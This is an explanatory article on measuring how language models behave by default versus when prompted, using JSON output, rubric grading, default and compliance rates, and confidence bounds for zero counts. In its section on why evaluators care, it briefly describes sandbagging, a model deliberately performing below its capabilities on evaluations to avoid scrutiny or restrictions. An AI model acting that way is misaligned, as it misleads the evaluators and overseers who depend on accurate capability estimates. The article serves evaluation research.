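# The gap between what language models do by default and what they can do when prompted

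## What it means for a model to be able to do something it does not do

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in response to an input, called a prompt. Small changes to a prompt can change the form of the response completely. Many models answer a plain question in paragraphs every time, but almost always return a table, a score sheet or a block of machine-readable data when the prompt includes a request for one. When a behaviour never appears, evaluators (the people who test models) have to consider whether the model is unable to produce it or nobody has requested it.

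### Why the prompt matters so much

A model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one according to those probabilities, and the model repeats the step with the new token added to the text. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of a response $y$, and $w$ the model's weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

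$$P_w(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_w(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A format corresponds to a set of responses, $F$, namely all the responses that have that format. Its probability is the sum over the set:

$$P_w(F \mid x) = \sum_{y \in F} P_w(y \mid x)$$

Changing the input $x$ is enough to change the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines inference, the stage at which people use a model, as generating outputs from an input by applying what the model learnt in training. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so a format that is nearly impossible under one prompt can be nearly certain under another with the same model.

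Much of the change can happen at the first token. A casual question about an essay makes words such as "This" or "The" likely openings, and once a response begins "This essay argues", the following tokens have to continue an English sentence. If the prompt requests structured data instead, the likely opening is a bracket, which makes further structure likely.

A nearly impossible output is also hard to distinguish from an impossible one by counting responses. Suppose a format has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in each response to some prompt. An evaluator who collects 200 responses has a probability of $0.99999^{200}$, or about 99.8%, of never seeing it.

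### JSON, rubrics and zero-shot tests

JSON, short for JavaScript Object Notation, is a plain-text format for passing data between programs. The marks for an essay might look like this:

```
{"thesis": 4, "evidence": 2,
 "organisation": 3, "style": 4,
 "comment": "Clear claim, thin support."}
```

In JSON, a colon separates each quoted name from its value, commas separate the pairs, and braces enclose the whole. A parser, the program that reads JSON, either accepts a text or rejects it, and one missing brace is enough for rejection. This makes JSON convenient for studying formats, because a parser can check in a fraction of a second whether a response is in the format.

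Marks like these usually rest on a rubric, a written scoring standard. A teacher's rubric might name four criteria and describe what a 1, a 3 and a 5 look like on each, and some rubrics add a reference answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics written for language models to apply. Each one gives a general definition of a trait, explains seven levels from −3 to +3 in detail, and includes example annotations that help the model tell neighbouring levels apart. A language model that grades text in this way is called a judge.

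A zero-shot test gives the model an instruction but no worked examples. Even a simple zero-shot test can measure whether the model follows a format as well as whether it knows the answer. In the zero-shot prompt of *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), the model must start its final answer with "Answer:", and the scoring covers only the text after that marker. A model that gave the right answer without the marker would get no credit.

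### Capability and propensity

Evaluators distinguish between a model's capabilities and its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, calls this the most fundamental distinction in AI evaluations. It says that tests of dangerous capabilities push a model to its limits, while tests of propensity show what it does by default.

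The habit of answering in prose is a propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues count stylistic preferences as propensities, along with biases, personality-like traits and value alignment. They also describe how a propensity can cause a failure that looks like a lack of ability. For example, an AI system may be able to assign staff to tasks in the most productive way, but still assign them poorly because it favours one gender or age group.

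Capability and propensity also behave differently as quantities. A standard model from educational testing gives the chance of success on a task as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the steepness of the curve. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can do as much harm as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

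$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the band within which the task goes well, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Their final version also steepens the curve for narrow bands. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, the falling factor tends to 1, which gives the ability curve as a special case. One of their examples is risk aversion, where a model with far too little is reckless and one with too much is paralysed.

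A moderate tendency also works best for output formats. A model with a very strong tendency to write JSON would use it even to chat with someone about an essay, while a model with a very weak one would break software that expects JSON. Neither failure would show whether the model can write JSON.

Distinguishing what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities) has some predictive value. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other of several propensities, and they predicted success on tasks better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. But if a prompt can change a propensity, a model's "default" tendency is just its tendency under some particular prompt. CeSIA's *Dangerous Propensity Evaluations* warns that evaluators risk measuring behavior they accidentally prompted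 for, and that most current techniques cannot cleanly separate capabilities from propensities.

### An invented example

The following example is fictitious. An evaluator sends each of 200 student essays to the same model twice, in separate conversations.

In one conversation the evaluator uses a default prompt, a plain request for the task that leaves the form of the answer open: "What do you think of this essay?" All 200 responses are prose comments. In the other, the evaluator uses an elicitation prompt, which is written to bring out a behaviour or ability that the default prompt may not reveal: "Score it on these four criteria and return JSON." The criteria are thesis, evidence, organisation and style. This time 196 of the 200 responses are valid JSON objects, and the parser rejects the other four.

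Two rates describe the result. The default rate is the share of responses to the default prompt that show the behaviour in question, here a valid JSON object:

$$\text{default rate} = \frac{\text{responses to the default prompt with the behaviour}}{\text{all responses to the default prompt}} = \frac{0}{200} = 0\%$$

The compliance rate is the share of responses that have the requested format when the prompt includes the request:

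$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{\text{responses in the requested format}}{\text{all responses to the request}} = \frac{196}{200} = 98\%$$

*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) found one kind of content in 0 of 300 ordinary responses and in 80% to 87% of responses to explicit requests for it.

### What the two rates support

A result of 0% by default and 98% when prompted shows only that the model can write the format, not that the scores inside the JSON are good or that the default test underestimated the model.

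*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a precise meaning for "can". It treats a task as out of reach when a model's chance of success is negligible, for instance when 128 attempts all fail, which puts the true success rate below roughly 3/128, or 2.3%, with 95% confidence. A task counts as feasible when the chance of success exceeds zero by a set margin, so that a lucky guess does not qualify. Writing the JSON object, which succeeded in 196 of 200 attempts, is plainly feasible.

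If the same rule were applied to the default prompt alone, zero successes in 200 attempts would mean that the same model, with the same weights, cannot produce JSON. Reliable success under one prompt shows that the model can do the task, as long as the prompt did not contain the finished answer, but failure shows only that the model does not do it under that particular prompt.

The parser checks braces, commas and quotation marks, not the quality of the scores. A model that gave every essay a 3 on every criterion could reach 98% as easily as one that agreed with experienced teachers.

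How reliably a model follows an output format may not indicate how well its answers agree with existing labels. Romero and colleagues had a model rate 8,376 test items against rubrics and return each rating as an interval enclosed in fixed tags. All but two of the responses parsed. Among those that parsed, the interval matched the item's stored label exactly in 30.5% of cases, and both ends were within one level of the label in 83.2%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the stored labels came from the model that generated the items and could be wrong.

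The default test did not underestimate the model's ability to produce structured grades, because a test can only underestimate an ability it measures. The evaluator asked "What do you think of this essay?", which is a request for an opinion, and received 200 opinions. If the test was about the quality of feedback, those responses may have deserved full marks. The mistake is to read the 0% as evidence that the model cannot produce structured grades.

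A convincing case of underestimation would need a task with known answers. The evaluator could take essays whose marks experienced teachers had agreed on, have the model mark them under both prompts, and check whether its marks were further from the teachers' under the default prompt. The evaluator could not infer the result of that comparison from the 0% or the 98%.

### The elicitation gap

The quantity that such a comparison produces is the elicitation gap, the score under an elicitation prompt minus the score under the default prompt, for the same model and the same items. With $S(p)$ for the model's average score on those items under prompt $p$,

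$$G(p_e, p_d) = S(p_e) - S(p_d)$$

where $p_e$ is the elicitation prompt and $p_d$ the default prompt. If a response earns 1 for being valid JSON and 0 otherwise, the gap in the invented example is $0.98 - 0 = 0.98$, or 98 percentage points. If the score is agreement with teachers' marks, the gap is unknown, because the prose comments may contain no marks to compare. The gap can also be negative, when the more elaborate prompt makes the answers worse.

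The formula includes both prompts because the gap is defined only for a particular pair of prompts. Suppose the evaluator tries a vaguer request, "Give your feedback as JSON", and 150 of 200 responses parse. The gap against the same default prompt is now 75 points, though the model is the same. The default prompt matters too. If the behaviour is giving a numerical mark, "What do you think of this essay?" might produce hardly any marks, and "Mark this essay" might produce one nearly every time, although neither prompt specifies the form of the answer. A statement like "this model has an elicitation gap of 98 points" is incomplete without both prompts and the score.

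Another weakness of the example is that its longer prompt adds both the four criteria and the request for JSON. This hardly matters for counting valid objects. But if the longer prompt also produced better marks, the evaluator could not tell whether the criteria or the format had improved them, and would need a third prompt that names the criteria but does not ask for JSON.

### Why evaluators care

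Evaluators often want to know about latent capabilities, which are abilities that a model's weights already support but that the default prompt does not bring out. Evaluators who take a missing behaviour for a missing ability will overlook them. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that it takes elicitation seriously because it may otherwise significantly underestimate what a model can do. It cites research in which elicitation techniques, including better prompts and access to tools, improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. According to *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025), people have drawn latent capabilities out of models many times, sometimes long after release. By then a developer or regulator may already have relied on an estimate that was too low.

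A model can score low because it gets the format wrong. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, listed failure to follow simple formatting among the "spurious" failures, which a modest fix removes and which have little to do with underlying ability. It advised evaluators to repair such failures or count the affected runs as successes, but described its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment. A low score can also result from sandbagging, though a prose answer to an open question is not evidence of it. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a model performing below its capabilities on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions.

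A model's default behaviour also matters in its own right, because most users never write an elicitation prompt. A teacher who types "What do you think of this essay?" will get prose, even if the model writes JSON well on request. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires companies to examine a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as a source of risk beyond its capabilities.

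## Measuring what the model does when it is not asked

A model that follows an instruction might have done the same thing without it, so a compliance rate means little without a default rate for comparison. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. They re-ran tasks with a rule left out of the prompt to see what the agents did by default. They then labelled each rule as matching the agents' default behaviour, conflicting with it, or neither, using their own judgement where the re-runs were inconclusive. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on the rules that conflicted with default behaviour than on the full set of rules.

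### Setting up the measurement

A default rate depends on the prompt, so the evaluator needs a prompt that resembles ordinary use and contains nothing about the form of the answer.

Wording that looks neutral can still steer a model. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a tree". Diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead. Words like "score", "list" or "fields" could affect formatting just as strongly, so an evaluator should remove them and try more than one neutral wording. In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model delete every request about format from 553 questions in public collections, then ran a second check for any it had missed.

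A system prompt is text that a company or developer places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists the ones used in the web and mobile apps for its Claude models. The version for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 2026, instructs the model to use as little formatting as clarity allows and to answer simple questions in sentences rather than lists. Anthropic does not apply these prompts to its API, the interface through which software sends prompts to the model. An evaluator who counts bullet points in the app therefore measures the combined effect of the model and Anthropic's instructions. This is the right way to learn what app users see, but the API with no system prompt is better for measuring the model's own default.

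Each prompt should also open a new conversation, because earlier turns are part of the model's input and one JSON answer makes another more likely. In an app, a new chat may not be enough, because Anthropic's apps can search past chats and build a memory from them, and users can save formatting preferences. The evaluator has to switch these features off or avoid the app.

A single response is one draw from a distribution, so the evaluator needs several responses to each prompt. The temperature setting controls how strongly the random choice of tokens favours the most likely ones, and at 0 the software should always pick the most likely. But when Parikh requested a temperature of 0 on 105 routes, each a model reached through a particular provider, answers became less varied on only 58. On the other 47, which included the routes for all the Claude models and for GPT-5 and its successors, answers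 varied as much as before. Of the 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with the provider's usual reasoning setting than with reasoning off. An evaluator should record the provider, the settings and the date along with the rate.

The evaluator also has to decide beforehand what counts as the behavior. For example, a model might write an introductory sentence before a JSON object in a code block. A strict parser would reject the whole response, while a person would count it as JSON. Either rule is defensible, but the evaluator has to use the same one to measure the default rate and the compliance rate.

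### What zero occurrences prove

Often the behaviour never appears under the default prompt. Suppose it has probability $p$ in each response, and the evaluator collects $n$ independent responses. The chance of seeing none is

$$P(0 \text{ occurrences}) = (1-p)^n$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, a run of $n$ responses without the behaviour would be rarer still. Solving for $p$ gives

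$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The same rule gave 3/128 for a task that a model failed 128 times. In the invented example, where none of 200 responses was JSON, the rule excludes default rates above about 1.5%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses.

Many papers instead report a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For a count of zero, *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives the upper end of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval as $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, which is roughly $3.7/n$.

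| Responses, none with the behaviour | One-sided 95% upper bound | Upper end of exact two-sided 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

If none of the sampled responses shows the behavior, the lower bound on its rate stays at zero however many responses the evaluator collects. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for harmful outputs, where the exact method could return only zero as its lower bound when the sample contained none.

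The formula also assumes that the responses are independent, and its bound applies only to the kind of prompt sampled. Asking about one essay 200 times gives a bound for that essay, while asking once about each of 200 essays gives a bound for essays of that kind, provided the evaluator picked them at random. Results from ten essays with 20 responses each are harder to interpret. If the essay largely determines whether JSON appears, the 200 responses provide little more information than ten would.

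Counting doesn't work for very rare behaviours. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when the true probability is far below $1/n$, the observed share is almost always zero, so counting cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. That paper uses importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to trigger the behaviour and then corrects the estimate for this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, so it requires access to the network itself. A check for JSON takes less computation if the provider reveals token probabilities, because the evaluator can read off the probability that the response opens with a brace. This misses JSON that comes after an introduction or inside a code block.

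Most comparisons of default and requested behaviour don't need this precision. If a model responds in JSON 98% of the time when asked, it hardly matters whether it does so 1% or 0.001% of the time by default. The extra precision is useful for claiming that a behaviour never happens, or when a product handles millions of conversations.

### None in 300 stories and pieces of advice

Shigemura looked for solutions with no causal explanation, in which a problem goes away through supernatural forces, unexplained coincidence or plot convenience. These appeared in 0 of 300 responses by default and in 80% to 87% on request. The result is a useful test of how much we can conclude from a zero. The ten scenarios included a shortage of resources, a conflict between people and a case of self-doubt. Each had a version that requested a short story and a version that requested practical advice, for instance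 for someone struggling to meet a deadline.

Shigemura ran these 20 prompts five times each on GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, resetting the session between rounds. None of the 150 stories or 150 pieces of advice contained a solution that relied on supernatural means or coincidence. In 90 separate trials, Shigemura asked the models outright for examples of such solutions. GPT-5.2 Instant produced them in 25 of 30 trials, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26 and Gemini 3 Pro in 24.

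The main weakness is that the two prompts set different tasks. The models wrote stories or gave advice by default, but listed examples on request. The 80% to 87% therefore shows that the models know what a miraculous rescue is, but does not measure how often they can build a story around one. A matched request would have kept the story and added only the missing element: "Write a short story about a character who faces an unexpected challenge, and let an unexplained coincidence solve it." Shigemura acknowledges that even permission to include supernatural elements might have changed the result.

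The 300 responses are also weaker evidence than their number implies. Half of them are practical advice, where waiting for a miracle would be a bad answer. With only the 150 stories, the upper bound is about 2% rather than 1%. The stories came from only ten prompts, all of which Shigemura had worded to be neutral about the solution. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always or never leads to a miracle, the upper bound on the share of such prompts that do would be about 26%.

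Shigemura labelled all 300 responses without a second annotator. The labelling rule also biased the count towards zero, because it excluded any solution that could be read as having a mechanism within the logic of the story, which might well include a wizard's spell. Shigemura used the models' web interfaces, so the measured default includes the effect of any system prompts there.

There is a small statistical slip as well. Shigemura reports intervals of 0% to 1.2% for all 300 responses and 0% to 3.6% for each model's 100, and names the Wilson method as their source. With a count of zero, the Wilson upper limit is

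$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

which gives 1.26% and 3.70%, or 1.3% and 3.7% after rounding. The exact binomial interval gives 1.22% and 3.62%, which match the printed figures. Nothing in the argument depends on the difference, but a reader who tried to reproduce the intervals with the named method would get different numbers.

Shigemura suggests that alignment training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, suppresses this content. The experiment can't show that because it includes no base model (a model before such training) and no stories by people given the same prompts. Perhaps most short stories about an unexpected challenge, whoever writes them, end with the character solving it. The study does support the narrower claim that, on these prompts, the models rarely or never produced miraculous solutions, although they could readily describe them.

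### The default answer can change with the format

Shigemura's two prompts set different tasks, but a second study changed little except the format. In July 2026, Parikh gave 44 models the 31 questions from an early version of the census (*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, 2026). Thirty had the form "Name a tree", and the last was "Pick a word". In plain chat, each question ended with "Reply with one word only." In five further rounds, Parikh replaced that sentence with a request for JSON, XML, YAML, CSV or an answer in square brackets. XML, YAML and CSV, like JSON, are plain-text formats for data. XML puts values between named tags, YAML writes a name and a value on each line, and CSV separates values with commas. There was no system prompt, the requested temperature was 1, and every model answered every question four times in each format.

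The questions have no wrong answers, so the study does not bear on whether JSON makes a model less accurate. Parikh measured how unusual each model's answers were, using a quantity called surprisal. For an answer $a$ from one model, let $c(a)$ be the number of times the other 43 models gave the same answer, $N$ the number of answers they gave in total, and $V$ the number of distinct answers from all the models together. Then

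$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{c(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

A model's score is the average score of its answers, in bits. Each extra bit means an answer is half as likely among the other models. Suppose the other models give 172 answers to "Name a tree", 160 of them "oak", and $V$ is 5. Then "oak" scores $-\log_2\frac{160+1}{172+5} \approx 0.14$ bits, and a tree that no other model named scores $-\log_2\frac{0+1}{172+5} \approx 7.5$ bits. The added 1 keeps the score of a new answer finite. Parikh compared answers only with others in the same format, JSON or plain.

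Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain chat to 1.58 under JSON, so the models' answers became more alike. In response to "Pick a word", the share of "serendipity" answers rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of distinct words fell from 52 to 36. The change varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32, whereas re-measurement alone would predict a fall of about 0.05. Only six of the 44 models had statistically significant changes individually, all of them decreases. Scores rose for 13 models, but a model's score can rise without any change in its answers if the other models converge on something else.

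Compliance with the requested format was high but uneven. The table shows how many models used each format correctly at least 90% of the time and, for those models only, how much average surprisal changed from plain chat.

| Requested format | Models complying at least 90% of the time (of 44) | Change in surprisal (bits) | "Serendipity" share for "Pick a word" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain chat | not applicable | not applicable | 41% |
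| JSON | 43 | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | 41 | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | 37 | −0.09 | 65% |
| CSV | 39 | −0.09 | 52% |
| Square brackets | 43 | +0.13 | 41% |

The 90% cut-off matters because a failure to follow the format can be mistaken for originality. Two models, Granite and MythoMax, produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time. Before Parikh excluded such cases, Granite's surprisal under CSV appeared to rise by 1.49 bits.

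Four responses per question are too few to establish what one model does by default. Parikh therefore looked for stable defaults, meaning answers that a model gave repeatedly although most models gave a different one, and found 144. Parikh then sampled each case another 20 times in plain chat and 20 times in JSON, within a single run. Most were real habits, with a median frequency of 90% in chat. Asking for JSON significantly changed the distribution of answers in 76 of the 144 cases (53%), often towards the most common answer.

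JSON responses also included answers that were absent from chat. When asked to name a colour, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "cerulean" in none of the 20 chat responses and all 20 of the JSON responses. With only 20 responses in each format, the rule for zero counts allows a true chat rate of up to about 14% and, by symmetry, a true JSON rate as low as about 86%. The two rates would still differ by about 72 points.

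The evidence for some of the other changes is weaker. The most common answer across all the models differed between chat and JSON in three of the 31 categories. One was insects, where the answer was "ant" in chat and "butterfly" in JSON. But when Parikh repeated the plain-chat questions in the autumn, the most common answer there had also changed from "ant" to "butterfly". Parikh also tried only one wording of each format request, so an apparent effect of JSON might partly be due to the wording.

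Enforcing the format lowered surprisal only slightly more than requesting it did. Some providers can enforce a format through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required structure. Among the 36 models whose providers accepted a strict JSON structure, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 with the request alone and 1.53 with both the request and enforcement.

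An evaluator therefore has to measure a default separately for each output format. A model that tends to give essays a 4 when it comments in prose might tend to give them a 3 in JSON. Parikh did not test grading, but an evaluator who sampled only chat responses could not rule out such a difference.

### Why chat models write prose and Markdown

Chat models write mostly in prose or in Markdown, which formats plain text with symbols such as hash signs for headings and asterisks for bold. Several causes are plausible, and the evidence for each is uneven.

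One source of models' Markdown habit is the text they learn from. Freeburg (2026) points out in *The Last Fingerprint* that GitHub, Stack Exchange and much other technical writing on the web use Markdown and that large training collections draw on them, though nobody has published a precise figure for the Markdown share. In a small test of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the base version produced 28 Markdown features in about 8,200 words of essays, so the habit was present before any training for chat. The version trained to follow instructions produced 5 in about 9,200 words, so later training reduced the habit in this model family.

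Freeburg asked 12 chat models for 1,000-word essays, ten from most of them, and counted headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists. GPT-4.1 produced 6.3 of these features per 1,000 words, while GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B produced none. When Freeburg added an instruction to write only in prose, the count was zero for every model except Claude Haiku 3.5, which still produced 0.9 per 1,000 words. The samples are small and cover only one kind of task, but they suggest that chat models don't share a single formatting default.

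Instruction tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on examples of requests and good responses, seems to give each model its own formatting habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell which model had written a text from its Markdown elements alone. The classifier was right 73.1% of the time for commercial chat models and 77.7% for instruction-tuned ones, compared with 38.5% for base models. The result does not separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of any training that followed it.

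The October version of Parikh's census examines the training stages more closely, though it covers answers rather than layout. It includes OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a copy of the model from each stage. The base version gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after instruction tuning and 57% after all further training. Most of the increase came at instruction tuning, though part of it reflects the model learning to answer questions at all, because Parikh had to sample the base version by having it continue text.

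Preference training may then reward structure. Developers collect human judgements of which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and adjust the chat model so that its responses score higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as evaluators, and reports an 89.5% preference for structured responses. It looks for the source of such biases in the data used to train reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) isolates formatting from content by scoring the same answer to a prompt $x$ twice, once in Markdown ($y^{md}$) and once in plain text ($y^{pl}$):

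$$\Delta(x) = f(x, y^{md}) - f(x, y^{pl})$$

where $f$ is the reward model's score. If $\Delta$ is positive, training for a higher score pushes the chat model towards Markdown even when the formatting adds nothing. The Llama comparison is a reminder that a developer's training can also push the other way.

Developers also write formatting rules down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of May 2024, a public description of how its models should behave, made Markdown the default for interactive use. That rule may have changed, since OpenAI updates the document continuously (*Model Spec*, 2025). Anthropic's April 2026 system prompt favors prose more strongly and excludes bullet points even from reports unless the user requests a list. The prompt is more specific than the other evidence, but it explains the model's behavior only in Anthropic's apps.

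The evidence so far concerns the choice between prose and Markdown. There is less evidence on why models don't use JSON by default, and the best of it is Parikh's comparison of formats. Asking for JSON or XML made answers significantly more alike, while asking for YAML or CSV had no reliable effect, even though all four are structured data formats and all four requests included a similar template. Parikh suggests this is because developers train models to answer in JSON and XML, mainly for tool use, where the model passes instructions to other software. Models encounter YAML and CSV mostly as text to read. If that is right, training has linked JSON to situations where software reads the output, and a casual question about an essay does not resemble those situations.

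The explanation fits the average results better than the results for "Pick a word", where "serendipity" became more common with all four data formats and was most common with YAML. Parikh takes this as a sign that ordinary training text also plays a part, but acknowledges that a study of outputs alone cannot fully separate its effect from that of tool-use training.

### How often JSON appears unrequested

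No one seems to have published a count of how often chat models return JSON without being asked. Freeburg's features do not include JSON, and Parikh's plain-chat questions required one-word answers.

Gao and colleagues came closest to measuring how often models produce machine-readable formats without being asked. They collected 9,100 responses from ten models to 910 questions that had no formatting instructions, then used a language model to label the formatting, recording about ten features per response. Their catalogue of 66 features includes a single entry for machine-readable blocks, covering JSON, YAML, XML and CSV, but they do not appear to have published its frequency. That figure would need careful interpretation, because 116 of the questions are about writing code and 93 are about extracting information, where a block of JSON could be a sensible part of the answer rather than a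 formatting habit.

An evaluator who needs to know how often a model produces JSON by default will have to measure it. A parser can do the counting. If one model produced no JSON in response to 3,000 varied, ordinary questions, its default rate for questions of that kind would be below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

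## Requesting the format and counting how often it appears

A compliance rate depends on how the evaluator requests the format and what counts as success. A request can be as weak as including the word "JSON" in a prompt or as strong as using software that blocks every other kind of output. Stronger methods produce more usable responses, but they make a high compliance rate weaker evidence about the model, because the method is partly responsible for it.

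### Four tests of one response

Suppose experienced teachers gave an essay 4 for thesis, 2 for evidence, 3 for organisation and 4 for style. A model marks the same essay and returns this object:

```
{"thesis": 4, "evidence": 3,
 "organisation": 3, "style": 4}
```

A parser accepts the text, so the response is valid JSON. The evaluator can then check it against a schema, a formal description of the fields an object must have and the values they may hold. Developers usually write schemas in JSON Schema. If the schema requires four fields, each with a whole number from 1 to 5, the object matches. Three of the four values agree with the teachers' marks, so 75% are correct. But the object fails the hardest test, which requires every field to be correct, because the evidence mark should be 2.

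| Response | Parses | Matches the schema | Correct values | Every field correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object above | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | No |
| The same, with 2 for evidence | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| The same, with "2" in quotation marks | Yes | No | 3 or 4, depending on the scoring rule | Depends on the scoring rule |
| The same, without the closing brace | No | No | None, unless software repairs it | No |

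Only the parsing and schema tests check the format. An evaluator who reports a compliance rate should say whether it counts outputs that parse or outputs that match the schema, because the two rates can differ widely when the schema is complicated.

### Naming the format, describing it and showing it

The weakest request only names the format, as in "Give your feedback as JSON." A valid response shows that the model can produce JSON and does so when asked. But the request doesn't specify field names, so one response might contain "thesis" and the next "thesis_score", and software that expects fixed names will reject some responses.

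A schema in the prompt specifies the field names. A response that matches the schema shows that the model can follow a description of a structure it may never have seen. With a schema, the typical failures are missing fields, values of the wrong type and fields at the wrong level of nesting. Worked examples can show details the schema leaves open, such as the length of a comment. But a prompt with examples is no longer a zero-shot test, and the model may succeed by copying their pattern.

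Early measurements found large differences between models and between prompts. In *StructuredRAG*, Shorten, Pierse and colleagues (2024) gave two models six tasks of 112 questions each and described the required JSON in the prompt. A response succeeded if it had the right field names and types, whether or not the answer was correct. Across 24 combinations of task, model and prompt style, the success rate averaged 82.55% and ranged from 0% to 100%. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 93.4%, and a compressed version of the much smaller Llama 3 8B averaged 71.7%. The most common failure was a chatty opening such as "Sure, I can help you with that!"

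A low rate in that study sometimes reflected the prompt rather than the model's ability. With one prompt style, Llama 3 8B succeeded only 25% of the time when it had to return a list of objects. Shorten and colleagues then had GPT-4 propose rewordings of the prompt, and one of the first ten reached 100%. They had only 40 examples for the search and 16 for testing. Succeeding on all 16 is compatible with a true rate of about 83%, which is still far above 25%.

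Scores from structured-output benchmarks are not always compliance rates. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, tested 18 formats with 2,035 examples, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 75.58 out of 100. For text formats such as JSON, the score is

$$s = 0.2\,s_{\text{syntax}} + 0.8\,s_{\text{keywords}}$$

where $s_{\text{syntax}}$ is 1 if the output parses and $s_{\text{keywords}}$ is the share of expected elements that it contains. A model that always wrote valid JSON but included only half of the expected elements would score 60. The average also covers web pages and diagrams, which another model judged from images. Converting text to Markdown was nearly solved, while all the models scored below 50 at turning text into Mermaid, a language for diagrams.

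### Starting the reply for the model

The first token largely determines the form of a response, so an evaluator can write that token instead of requesting it, a technique called prefilling. To get JSON, for example, the evaluator puts an opening brace at the start of the model's turn, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response* has an example in which Claude 2.1 completes a product description as JSON after a supplied brace.

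Prefilling measures how well a model continues a format rather than how readily it starts one. A model that would open with a brace once in 1,000 responses might still finish the object correctly every time when given the brace. Parsing can fail if the software doesn't restore the opening brace, which is missing from the model's output, or if the model adds a remark after the closing one.

Anthropic's newest models no longer accept prefilled responses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, such requests return an error, as they did with Claude Fable 5.1, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. The new models also reject requests that force them to call a tool and fill in its inputs, which is another way to obtain JSON. Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own computers can still prefill, because they control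 all the text the model continues.

### Validating and retrying

Software can also check each response against the schema and, after a failure, resend the original prompt, either unchanged or with the error message added, for example that the "style" field is missing. Success shows that the model can produce the format within a given number of attempts with the help of a checker.

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) tested this method on 9,558 schemas from real software and measured coverage, the share of schemas for which the model produced a matching object. GPT-5 nano's coverage was 86% on the first attempt and 94% after up to five retries with error messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 91% to 98%.

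The error messages helped little on average. Retrying from scratch after each failure brought GPT-5 nano to the same 94% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 97%. The messages helped more with difficult schemas. On the largest, with more than 500 fields, they raised GPT-5 nano's final coverage from 86.6% to 92.1%.

The final figures also show that failures were not random. If GPT-5 nano had an independent 86% chance at every attempt, the chance of at least one success in six attempts would be

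$$1 - 0.14^6 \approx 99.999\%$$

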